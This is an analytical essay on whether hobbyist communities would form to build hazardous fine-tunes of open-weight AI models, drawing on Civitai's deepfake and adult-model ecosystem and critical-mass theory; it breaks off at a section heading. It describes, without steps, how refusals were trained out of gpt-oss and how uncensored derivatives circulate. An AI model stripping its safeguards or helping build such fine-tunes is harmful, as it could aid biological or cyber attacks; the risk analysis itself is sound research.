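# Whether hobbyist fine-tuning communities would form around hazardous AI capabilities

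## Open models, fine-tunes and what the question asks

Hobbyist fine-tuning communities modify AI models that companies or laboratories have published and share the results, mostly without pay. The best-known ones formed around image generators, where people who wanted uncensored models built a large public community within months of the first open release. A newer question is whether similar communities would form around models that help with biological or cyber attacks. The answer affects how cautious developers should be about publishing capable models.

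### Open weights

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can watch for abuse, block requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer has none of those controls over a downloaded copy.

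People often call such models "open source". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for most of them, because the developers do not publish the training data or pipeline. The missing data rarely stops someone from altering a model, since the weights are enough to work with. Tse and colleagues also stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

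### What people make from them

A derivative is a model made from another model. The basic kind is the fine-tune, a model changed by further training on chosen data, such as medical notes or fiction in a certain style. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, but it is not trivial. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found wide demand for fine-tuning and persistent technical problems with it. Most of the discussion was about smaller models, which need less hardware.

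A LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the whole model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, sets out the arithmetic for one of the tables of numbers inside the model, W, which has d rows and k columns. The original model turns an input x into Wx. With the LoRA attached, it computes Wx + BAx, where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the add-on holds 131,072, which is less than one per cent as many. Sixteen was the median r among 7,051 public LoRAs for seven popular language models that Kliukovkin surveyed in November 2026. For a model with eight billion parameters, the median LoRA file was 160 MiB, against roughly 16 gigabytes for the model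 itself.

A merge combines the parameters of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them in chosen proportions. Merging can be done without training, and *Model Merging* (2026) describes users doing it on consumer hardware. The same paper says merges make up roughly 30% of the entries on one well-known leaderboard of open language models. They are much less common elsewhere. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family relations among 1.86 million models and found merges considerably rarer than other derivatives. Merges may be more common on the leaderboard because it attracts people competing for a score.

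People also repackage models, compressing or converting them to run on ordinary hardware, usually by storing each number less precisely, and intending their behaviour to stay the same. Repackaging determines which models most people can run. *Darwin Family* (2026), a paper on one family of merged models, reports about 33,000 downloads of the makers' own files and about 63,600 of copies repackaged by others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups specialising in this work accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models across Hugging Face.

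Modified models can themselves be modified. Laufer and colleagues trace 146 derivatives of a single IBM language model over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's release, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were repackaged copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants.

### How much of this there is

A hub is a site where people publish, rate and download derivatives. Civitai is a hub for image models, and Hugging Face is the largest hub overall. When the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said the site had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) had put the number of models at just over 1.5 million in March 2025, so the number doubled in about eighteen months. *The Appeal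 and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRAs alone in the hundreds of thousands.

The number of derivatives among the 3 million depends on how they are counted. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review of the site, credited Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads. By its count, Qwen's share of new derivatives of the leading open language models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. People who modify models will evidently leave one base model for a better one within a couple of years.

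Many of these people have no organizational affiliation. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the share of downloads going to models from unaffiliated individuals rose from about 17% up to 2022 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69% to 37%.

The totals overstate the size of the active community, though. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on every public model on Hugging Face in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB, only 66,909 (7%) had two or more "likes". This figure is rough, because the size limit will also have excluded many LoRAs. Downloads are similarly concentrated, with 2,875 models accounting for 49.6% of the total in Longpre and colleagues' data. Hugging Face's review gives the same percentage for only 200 models, which looks like a misreading of how the researchers drew their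 sample. Downloads are also a loose measure of use. Lambert and Brand point out that automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers.

The open-model ecosystem is very large, but most uploads get almost no response. Making and posting a hazardous derivative is easy enough that somebody will probably do it, but it is much less common for other people to test a derivative and improve on it.

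### Willingness and ability

Developers train most of the models they release to decline certain requests. Willingness is whether a model attempts what a user asks, and ability is whether it can do the task well. A model may decline a task it could do, or agree to one it cannot do.

The clearest demonstration comes from gpt-oss, an open-weight language model that OpenAI published in August 2025. Before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made harmful versions of it to see how dangerous an outsider could make it. The ordinary model scored zero on a biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer. The team then trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without hurting its general performance, and gave it further training in biology. The altered model outscored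 human experts on the written test, which showed that refusal had hidden a real ability. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

The most important measure is ultimately uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Measuring it requires testing people as well as models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt a set of tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

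The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps, and a later pooled analysis suggested they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though the range of estimates included no benefit. Limited ability was part of the problem, as the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Much stronger models have come out since these mid-2025 ones, so the numbers are a poor guide to uplift today. The trial does show that a model that complies can still be little practical help.

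### Three kinds of derivative

The distinction gives three kinds of derivative, which public discussion often conflates. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), for instance, groups together models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks and models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

A generally uncensored model is about as capable as the original, but someone has altered it so that it no longer refuses requests the original developer trained it to refuse, whatever the subject. The models Hong and colleagues used were similar only in that their filters were off. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) documents a fast-growing supply of public derivatives whose makers removed the safeguards on purpose.

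Training a model for legitimate work, such as designing proteins or finding flaws in a company's network, makes it more capable in that field. But biology and security skills are useful to attackers as well as defenders, and Wallace and colleagues note that this kind of training could produce dangerous capability as a by-product. Fine-tuning can also accidentally make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards.

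A hazardous fine-tune is a derivative that someone has made better at a task that could cause mass harm, not just more willing to attempt it. Among the few well-documented examples are OpenAI's in-house versions of gpt-oss, which were not hobby projects and were never released. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training systems and assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they noted that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have. Even so, the resulting model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on only one of the company's own biology tests. The safety review in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Newer open-weight models are more capable to begin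 with, so these results no longer show how capable a fine-tune could become. The kinds of resources involved still help show how much harder it is to add ability than to remove refusals.

A model's file doesn't always show which category the model belongs to. A security model trained by a defender may have nearly the same abilities as one trained by an attacker, and differ only in its maker's purpose and choice of data. A hub that wanted to host one and ban the other would have to judge from the description on the page.

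### What counts as a hobbyist community

A hobbyist community here means people who make, test, improve and share derivatives of open models in public, mostly unpaid. Testing and improving are essential, so a large collection of uploads that nobody tries does not count.

In criminal markets, by contrast, sellers supply tools to buyers who mean to break the law. A paid malware generator is hard to classify if it was built on an uncensored model that a hobbyist gave away. 10a Labs lists malware generators among the applications that use uncensored models. The seller belongs to the criminal market, but the hobbyist may belong to the fine-tuning community and never have heard of the seller.

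A firm that runs a commercial service earns money from access and pays its staff. Some firms also give uncensored models away, and Wallace and colleagues cite companies among the sources of such models. Hobbyists can build on these free releases. A company's release shows that someone found the work worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that unpaid volunteers would have done it.

A lone actor works for private ends and needs no one's feedback. A prolific uploader who works alone is a borderline case. Ten authors produced 32% of the LoRAs in Kliukovkin's survey, and a person could post hundreds of files without talking to another user. That person becomes part of a community once others test the files, report what fails and make new versions.

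### The question in its exact forms

"Would a community form?" covers three questions, and they could have different answers.

- Would a dedicated public community arise? That would mean strangers openly publishing hazardous fine-tunes, comparing them and improving on one another's work, in places a newcomer could find. Such a community would be easy to observe, so failing to find one counts as real evidence.
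- Would a small hidden one arise? A few dozen people in a private group could do the same work with far less exposure. They would have fewer testers and less spare expertise, and outsiders might not learn of them for a long time. Failing to find one therefore proves much less.
- Would harm require either? A few dangerous people might simply use general tools that a harmless majority made for its own purposes, which can be called a free ride.

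The third question can make the other two less important than they seem. Tse and colleagues observe that once one person has made a malicious version of a model, others can pass it on, so a single modification may serve many users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is the few who are highly motivated.

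However, Tse and colleagues also argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. If they are right, the actors most able to make a hazardous fine-tune of a frontier model least need hobbyists' help. An amateur with bad intentions would depend much more on what others had already published.

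## How communities formed around image models

The best-documented case of amateurs publishing models for one another began with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Stability AI released it on 22 August 2022. OpenAI's DALL-E did much the same job, but Stable Diffusion was open-weight and could run on a home computer with a powerful enough graphics card. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, identified this as the crucial difference. Within three months, a hub called Civitai had opened for models derived from Stable Diffusion.

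### Who was already waiting

Two groups had formed before the release, one of which mostly wanted to make art. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that OpenAI demonstrated DALL-E in early 2021 but published only one component, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Enthusiasts built their own image generators around that component and shared them through social media and the chat service Discord.

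The other group made deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos of real people, most of them pornographic. Deepfake communities reached 100,000 members, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). When Reddit banned its deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to a dedicated site. Some programmers worked on the tools publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Gorwa and Veale, in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), describe a popular face-swapping project there whose contributors set up anonymous second accounts to work on it. This is uncommon on GitHub, where programmers normally want credit, and it suggests the contributors expected that being linked to the project would hurt them.

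Stable Diffusion attracted a broader group. *Promptify* (2023) interviewed six people who had posted repeatedly on the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit: two professional digital artists, two hobbyists and two novices. All six ran the model on their own graphics cards through the same free interface, which they said was popular partly because it was easy to install. Six people are too few to estimate each group's share of the community, but evidently a novice could get started.

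### From one model to many

*Illustrator discovers her art was used to train an AI art generator* (Boing Boing, 2022) reports that Stability AI trained its model on more than 100 terabytes of images and that the finished file was about 4 gigabytes. Few hobbyists could have afforded to build such a model, but they could modify one. The article describes a version that a young engineer in Halifax, Canada, trained to imitate one illustrator. She found it invasive to have her name attached to it, while he thought it was inevitable and also legal, since nobody can copyright a style. Rukavina, a blogger who read about the case, followed a video tutorial and trained a version on 18 photographs of himself. An hour later he was generating portraits of himself as a cartoon and a 1920s film star.

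That November, Stability AI gave people another reason to make their own versions. It had removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0, and the new model was also worse at drawing celebrities and imitating named artists. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reported that users complained of censorship. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that an open model could not safely include both children and sexual content. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, one group planned to crowdfund a model without restrictions. Mostaque compared the model to a pizza base to which the community would add its own toppings, and told users who missed the celebrities that they could train them back in.

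Many users stayed with an older version. Two years later, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai, accounting for 31% of them, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024). The newer version's lack of sexual content was probably one reason. The growing stock of LoRAs for 1.5 was another, since a LoRA needs a compatible base model.

### Publishing, rating and requesting on Civitai

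Civitai opened in November 2022, when many of the same base models were already on Hugging Face. Its main novelty was its presentation. The site showed large example pictures for each model, and logged-in users could rate, like and comment on it. Gorwa and Veale quote one user who said you could tell the models on Civitai apart "instantly at a glance". By August 2023 the site had tens of thousands of fine-tuned models and an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month, with fewer than ten reported employees.

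Makers got feedback from users in the comments. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* describes a user of one pornographic LoRA complaining that an ordinary phrase in the prompt spoiled the picture. The maker apologised and hoped to fix the problem in an update.

Civitai also encouraged competition. After an illustrator objected to a model that copied his style, staff emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation, with one of his prints as first prize. The email listed eight entries, including a merge and others whose names marked them as second or third versions. Staff told him that his complaint had prompted more people to make models of his work.

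In October 2023 the site added "bounties", in which a user describes what they want and offers a reward in the site's currency, and other users compete to supply it. This let people with no technical skill influence what got made.

There was almost no moderation at first. Staff told users that they had copied the site's terms of service from standard hosting terms and that none of them were lawyers. Fuller rules followed in mid-2023.

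### Why small files suited amateurs

Early fine-tunes were usually complete copies of the model, several gigabytes each, and LoRAs took up far less space. Researchers first developed LoRAs for language models, but they also work very well for image models, because 10 to 20 images are enough to teach a model a face or a style. By late 2024, Civitai hosted more than 225,000 lightweight fine-tunes, and 97% of them were LoRAs.

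Users can also combine LoRAs, so each maker only has to produce one small piece, such as a pose or a drawing style. A combination can be harmful even if each file follows the site's rules. 404 Media found people combining models of real women with pornographic ones that other users had made.

Low cost also means failures don't matter much. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a case study in which Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, says Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. This is a vendor's figure, so it deserves some caution. Based on Wagner and Cetinic's totals, users published only about 8,500 add-ons a month on average in the site's first two years. Even if Runpod's number is ten times too high, most LoRAs never reach the public pages. Presumably many are failed attempts, and others are for private use.

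### What three studies counted

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined how easily people could get models of real individuals. They collected public data on every Civitai model tagged "celebrity" up to December 2024, without running any of the models. The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each, and four-fifths were LoRAs. Some depicted people who were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

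The uploaders were a mixed group of 2,804 people. One had posted 975 of the models, while almost half had posted only one.

The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the models target women, comes from a second, smaller dataset. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for derivatives of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open image model. They dropped the rarely downloaded ones and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They judged that 2,083 of these depicted real people, and that 2,008 of those depicted women. The result probably also holds for the larger dataset, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models were of women.

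Wagner and Cetinic studied the whole of Civitai, covering 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from roughly the site's first two years. Various add-ons made up 94% of the published models, and 33,804 of these (15%) were flagged as depicting a real person. That count is close to Hawkins and colleagues' total, although the two teams used different labels.

The researchers also found that the share of images marked "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They counted everything above the site's mildest rating, so the figure includes revealing clothing and some violence as well as pornography. Automatic filters also tend to rate pictures of women as more explicit than they are. The increase is therefore more informative than the share at any one time, provided the site rated images in much the same way throughout.

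The bounties are more direct evidence than either study of what people wanted but could not find. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of them, from mid-October 2023 to the end of January 2025. The largest group, 2,984, were for LoRAs, and 1,475 were for finished images. Most requesters therefore wanted a tool they could reuse. About 84% of the bounties ended with an award, so the site's makers could generally supply what people asked for.

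Ghosh and colleagues classed 48% of the requests as adult content. Their standard was stricter than Wagner and Cetinic's, requiring either at least one example image rated "R" or above or an explicit request in the text. By September 2024, such requests made up more than half of each week's total. Fictional characters came next, at 30%. Only 323 requests (about 7%) were for real people, 289 of them women, and 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. Civitai banned requests for real people partway through the period, and requesters had good reason to leave out a sexual purpose, so the true number of sexual requests for real people may well be higher.

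The payments were small, averaging $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest. They totaled about $27,000, not counting any private payments. The most active fifth of requesters posted roughly half of the bounties.

### Sexual content and images of real people

Demand for sexual pictures in general overlaps with demand for pictures of real people, but organised demand for AI-made images of real people came first. Deepfake communities were already large in 2018, more than four years before Stable Diffusion. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, records users of the forum 4chan making celebrity pornography with a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion before its official release. The first celebrity model appeared on Civitai in the month the site opened.

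General sexual content seems to have become more common than content depicting real people, accounting for nearly half of the bounties against 7%. The balance varies by base model, though. In December 2024, 44% of the Flux LoRAs that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people.

People who wanted uncensored models were a large and growing part of the community, but artists and fans with other interests were building it at the same time. In January 2023 most images on Civitai had the mildest rating. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) lists "game" and "cartoon" beside "celebrity" among the site's most frequent tags, and Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "anime" on roughly 30% of models. Anime fans also contributed useful material. Members of one anime image board had spent years tagging pictures for their own purposes, and more than 70% of the roughly 11,000 popular models whose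 training captions could be traced had used captioning software based on those tags.

### Five conditions

The case of image models suggests five conditions for a community of this kind: enough demand, cheap tools, results users can check quickly, a hosting site that tolerates the work, and little personal downside for contributors. A single success can't show that each condition was necessary, but some comparisons within the case help show which were.

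The evidence is strongest for demand. Making a LoRA of an actor takes no more effort than making one of an actress, and the same tools, site and rules apply to both. Yet Hawkins and colleagues' hand-labelled set contained 74 models of men and 2,008 of women. On Civitai, the models of men had 24,000 downloads, compared with almost 1.5 million for the models of women. Few models of men were uploaded because demand for them was weak. Without strong demand for something, whether anime or pornography, Civitai would probably have been a small site for enthusiasts.

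Cheaper tools seem to have affected how large the community grew more than whether it formed. People were already competing to improve models in Civitai's first winter, and none of the eight contest entries was labeled a LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tune. The deepfake forums had also grown large with much clumsier software. Uploads of celebrity models jumped when Flux came out in August 2024, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute largely to cheaper and easier fine-tuning, though Flux also made better pictures, and that may explain part of the jump. But if Stability AI had kept Stable Diffusion on its own servers instead of releasing it for free, hobbyists would have had to go on assembling weaker generators from whatever parts companies chose to publish.

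The effect of quick checking is harder to assess, because there was no comparable community whose members couldn't see their results. Users did prefer Civitai to Hugging Face because it showed them what each model produced. *Customization under Fire* adds that people choose add-ons by preview pictures, titles and ratings, and have no practical way to inspect a file for hidden malicious changes. Their ratings therefore reflect only what shows up in a picture. If the qualities people cared about had not been visible, Civitai could still have collected files, but its ratings would have done little to improve them.

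For the tolerant host there is a useful comparison. Hugging Face forbids models of people who have not consented, while Civitai at the time had no such explicit rule. In the hand-labelled data, real people were the subject of 18% of the Civitai models and 4% of those on Hugging Face. Civitai's better display of pictures could explain some of that gap. But models with openly sexual names made up about 4% on both sites, so display is unlikely to be the whole explanation. (The samples do differ, as the Civitai one included only LoRAs.)

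The deepfake makers whom Reddit expelled in 2018 found another host, so no particular host was essential. That second site closed in May 2025, when a service provider cut it off, and Civitai announced the removal of its models of real people the same month. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes such closures as acute disruptions to which makers and sites routinely adapt. If every large host had refused deepfake makers from the start, they would probably still have gathered somewhere, but casual anime fans would have been less likely to come across them.

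Makers had little to lose, which matters because the rewards were so small. Tips for all the celebrity models on Civitai totaled about $1,500. A few makers earned a living elsewhere. 404 Media's *How makers of nonconsensual AI porn make a living on Patreon* quotes one who had come to depend on paying subscribers. Patreon, a subscription site, removed his page only after a reporter asked about it. He lost income, but most makers had none to lose and could work under a pseudonym. The Halifax engineer discussed his model openly with a journalist.

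Making or sharing sexual images of children has much more serious consequences. It is a crime in many countries, often a serious one, and Civitai bans such images. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic depictions of minors, although the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse material. The ban and the threat of prosecution applied at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Wagner and Cetinic still found terms for sexualised drawings of children in the training captions of 5.6% of the popular models whose captions they could read.

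If ordinary contributors had faced anything like that risk, the community would probably have been far smaller and less open. Almost half of the uploaders in Hawkins and colleagues' data had posted only one model, and they would have had the least reason to continue.

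## How many interested people a community needs

Most of Civitai's visitors never made a model, but the site had so many visitors that it grew anyway. Hazardous fine-tunes would interest far fewer people. How much that matters depends on how many of those people need to contribute, a question sociologists and economists were studying long before anyone shared models.

### Why a few people can provide for everyone

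In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because those who do nothing get the benefit anyway. His argument applies to model files on public hubs. Anyone can download a file whether or not they helped make it, so most people have reason to wait for somebody else to do so. Olson also expected larger groups to find it harder to act.

Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, pointed out that members of a group differ widely in their interest and resources. They imagine a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close. Each owner stands to lose $20,000, and a legal campaign costing $100,000 would save the school. No ordinary owner would pay for that alone. But a developer who owned 50 of the homes would stand to lose $1 million, and would come out $900,000 ahead by paying the whole bill. The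 critical mass is the small set of unusually interested or well-resourced people who contribute heavily while most others do little or nothing.

Whether they act also depends on how the chance of success grows with effort. Suppose a group has already contributed r units of effort, which gives it a chance P(r) of getting what it wants, and the next unit would raise that chance by P′(r). A member who values success at V and avoiding another unit of effort at k gains by contributing when V × P′(r) is greater than k.

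Oliver and colleagues illustrate this with pothole repairs. In a middle-class district, the first phone call to city hall might raise the chance of a repair to 40% and the second to 70%, with each later call adding less. Somebody calls, and the neighbours free-ride. In a poor district with little political influence, the first 20 calls might raise the chance to only 1%, the next 20 to 10%, and another 20 to 90%. Nobody gains by calling first, so usually nobody calls unless someone with a very large stake makes the early calls or people agree to act together. After that, others have more reason to call, and participation can grow quickly.

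Removing a model's refusals seems to require few contributors, since one altered file gives other users nearly everything they wanted. Adding a hazardous ability probably takes much larger contributions before anyone benefits, given the budget and expertise OpenAI used to alter gpt-oss. A tenth of the specialised training data might be of almost no use to anyone.

A larger population helps in either case. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) considers goods that cost the same to provide however many people use them, which is nearly true of a downloadable file. If one person in 100 is willing and able to provide such a good alone, the chance that a group of n includes at least one provider is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for a group of 10, 63% for a group of 100 and almost 100% for a group of 1,000.

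A larger group can need fewer contributors than a smaller one. Suppose a group wants a $125 piece of software and the average member would give $5. If everyone would give the same amount, 25 people have to pay. If a few members would give much more than average, Oliver and Marwell calculate that 15 contributors are enough in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000, because larger groups have more very generous members.

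Those few people also have to find one another. Oliver and Marwell doubt that, if social ties in a large city were random, five people who would each give $1 million to a geology museum would ever meet. Rich people mostly know other rich people, but people who want to make hazardous models have no such social circle, and they'd have good reason not to advertise their interest.

None of this gives a number of interested people above which a community forms. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), a later review of their own work, Oliver and Marwell object to treating the critical mass as simply a threshold. That reading fits only cases like the poor district's, where early effort achieves little. They conclude that "there are no general principles of collective action" and that the particulars of each case have to be considered first.

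### Why users make things and give them away

*Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks* (von Hippel, 2002) argues that users can develop and distribute products without manufacturers if some of them gain enough from innovating, some have a reason to reveal what they made, and copies spread cheaply enough to compete with commercial products. Its main example is Apache, the program that ran about 60% of the world's websites at the time. After Apache's original author left the project in 1994, eight people who used the program for their own sites collected the existing fixes and continued developing it.

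The surveys von Hippel cites found that between 10% and 38% of users had developed something for themselves, but several of those surveys sampled experts or keen enthusiasts. In *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (2013), von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers surveyed a representative sample of 1,173 British adults and found that 6.1% had done so. That figure covers consumer products of every kind, so the share who would work on any particular one must be much smaller.

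Money is only a small part of why people do this. In *Free Innovation* (2017), von Hippel calls such people "self-rewarded", meaning that their reward is using the thing, the fun of making it, what they learn or the satisfaction of helping others. They then lose little by giving the result away, and may gain improvements from other users or a better reputation.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Von Hippel (2005) observes in *Why Users Often Freely Reveal Their Innovations* that when several people know much the same thing, the one with the least to lose by publishing decides for all of them whether it stays secret. This is worrying for hazardous models, because if ten people can each make the same one, any of them can post it even if the other nine don't.

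But people often don't share their work. The library software users von Hippel and colleagues studied had shared 56% of their modifications. They kept the rest to themselves because they had no convenient forum or thought the work was too specialised to interest anyone. Sports enthusiasts were less willing to share in communities whose members competed with one another. A person planning an attack has an even stronger reason to stay quiet, since publishing would draw attention and might help the defenders.

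### What forms around models on Hugging Face

Von Hippel's examples involve software and equipment that people can improve piece by piece, which is harder to do with models. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examines whether collaborative communities form around models anyway. It uses data on 1,122,334 models that 247,838 authors posted to Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024, including every comment and proposed change.

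No community formed around the great majority of models, and only 94,997 (8.5%) had any discussion. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two participants. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, Choksi and colleagues found an early burst of comments that mostly died away within about 50 days. The decline was more consistent for models that attracted more people, whereas popular software projects usually last longer. This may be partly because a famous model attracts a crowd at launch and so has more activity to lose.

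People who stopped working on a model may have stayed on the hub. Comments in a three-month span rose by 769% over the study period. Choksi and colleagues found that users who ran models on Apple computers moved from each new release to the next, as did people interested in role-playing and in adult content. They call this pattern nomadic. These groups can keep their skills and contacts while abandoning every model they work on. The study leaves out discussion on Discord and Reddit, where some of the closest collaboration takes place, so it understates how much community there is.

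Most participants were users more than developers. They asked for help, documentation or access, and the changes outsiders proposed were mainly to the documentation. An outsider can correct one line of a program but has no comparable way to correct one fact in a model with billions of parameters.

Geneformer, a model that predicts patterns in gene activity, was an exception. It was among the ten models with the most sustained participation, and outsiders made substantive technical contributions to it. Its maintainer represents a consortium of researchers and answered the requests that Choksi and colleagues describe. A lasting community can therefore form around a biological model, at least when its members are scientists who share a professional use for it and can work under their own names.

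The communities did little to govern themselves, and the rules for a model came mostly from its licence and from whoever controlled its page. Meta required users of its Llama 3 model to accept a licence and provide contact details. One thread about rejected requests drew 53 replies, and some users directed others to copies uploaded elsewhere. OrangeMix, a popular anime image model, belonged to one person. Its page warned that many of its ingredients came from a leaked model and made users responsible for any sexual images, but an active group still formed around it.

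Choksi and colleagues argue that short-lived groups have little chance to develop norms or hold anyone accountable. Members of a hazardous community could likewise ignore one another's objections, because anyone who disliked the rules on one model's page could move to another's. This turnover would also make it harder for them to build expertise in one place.

### Three demands that look alike

Counting interested people requires some idea of what they want. People could download the same uncensored model for three different reasons, and a download count doesn't show how many had each one.

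A hazardous fine-tune would most directly serve people who want to cause harm, for example by releasing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's computers. They are unlikely to form a public community, because an attacker has little reason to share a working tool or maintain it for strangers. Cybercriminals need tools more regularly, but they compete with one another and can sell what they make, so their work is more likely to end up in a criminal market than on a hobbyist's page.

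A much larger group wants models for legitimate work that resembles the harmful use. A security tester needs a model that can find flaws, and a virologist may need one that discusses dangerous viruses without refusing. These people have data, expertise and often employers who reward published work. They are the most likely source of new capabilities, as Geneformer suggests. But their interest is limited to what their work requires. A virologist studying how a virus enters cells has no professional reason to train a model to help a novice release it.

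Other people object on principle to a model that refuses its owner. They may never ask about weapons, and removing refusals in general satisfies them. They might plausibly make uncensored models, but they are unlikely to make hazardous fine-tunes, which would require collecting specialised data on a subject they may not care about.

A provocateur might go further. Choksi and colleagues mention GPT-4chan, a language model that its maker trained on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and then used to write thousands of posts there. But the maker could take the training text from a public forum, and anyone could see that the imitation worked. Someone who wanted to make the same kind of point with a biological weapons model would have neither advantage.

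Adding the three groups together would therefore overstate support for a hazardous community. Without meaning to, the second group could still give an attacker the ability to act, and the third could provide the willingness.

### An illustrative calculation

Civitai offers a rough illustration of scale, not a forecast. The site had about 3 million accounts, and Wagner and Cetinic studied about 230,000 models, or one for every 13 accounts. If 5,000 people were interested in some hazardous capability, they would produce about 385 models at Civitai's rate. At a rate a hundred times lower, which might be more realistic for harder and riskier work, they would produce about four.

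Even 385 models might not form much of a community. If they attracted discussion as rarely as models on Hugging Face do, only about 33 would get any comments, and if there were just four models, probably none would.

The number of models per account is a poor guide to how many people contribute, though, because many accounts belong to people who only look or download, and one person can post hundreds of models. A few makers also produce a disproportionate share of uncensored language models. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted averaged about 12 per uploader, while the Hugging Face models in Choksi and colleagues' data averaged 4.5 per author. Applying those two averages to Civitai's total number of models would imply between 19,000 and 51,000 makers, or one in 160 to one in 59 accounts.

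| Rate compared with Civitai's | Models from 5,000 people | Makers among them | Chance of at least one maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 385 | 31–85 | almost 100% |
| Ten times lower | 38 | 3–8 | at least 95% |
| A hundred times lower | 4 | fewer than one | 27–57% |

The last column uses Oliver and Marwell's formula and assumes that people decide independently. In the middle row, the pool almost certainly contains someone who will make a hazardous model, but only a handful of such people. That is enough for a first upload but probably too few for an active exchange of improvements.

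The proxy has other faults that are harder to correct. It leaves out people who test models, write guides or prepare data without uploading anything. It counts a LoRA of a cartoon character and a biology fine-tune as equal work. It also depends on the rate staying the same as the pool shrinks, but Civitai's makers benefited from other people's tools and attention. A group of 5,000 would have less of both, unless it could get them from a larger community. The DIY biology movement is tiny next to Civitai's audience, and most of its members would have no interest in such a model.

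### Whether a handful of skilled makers is enough

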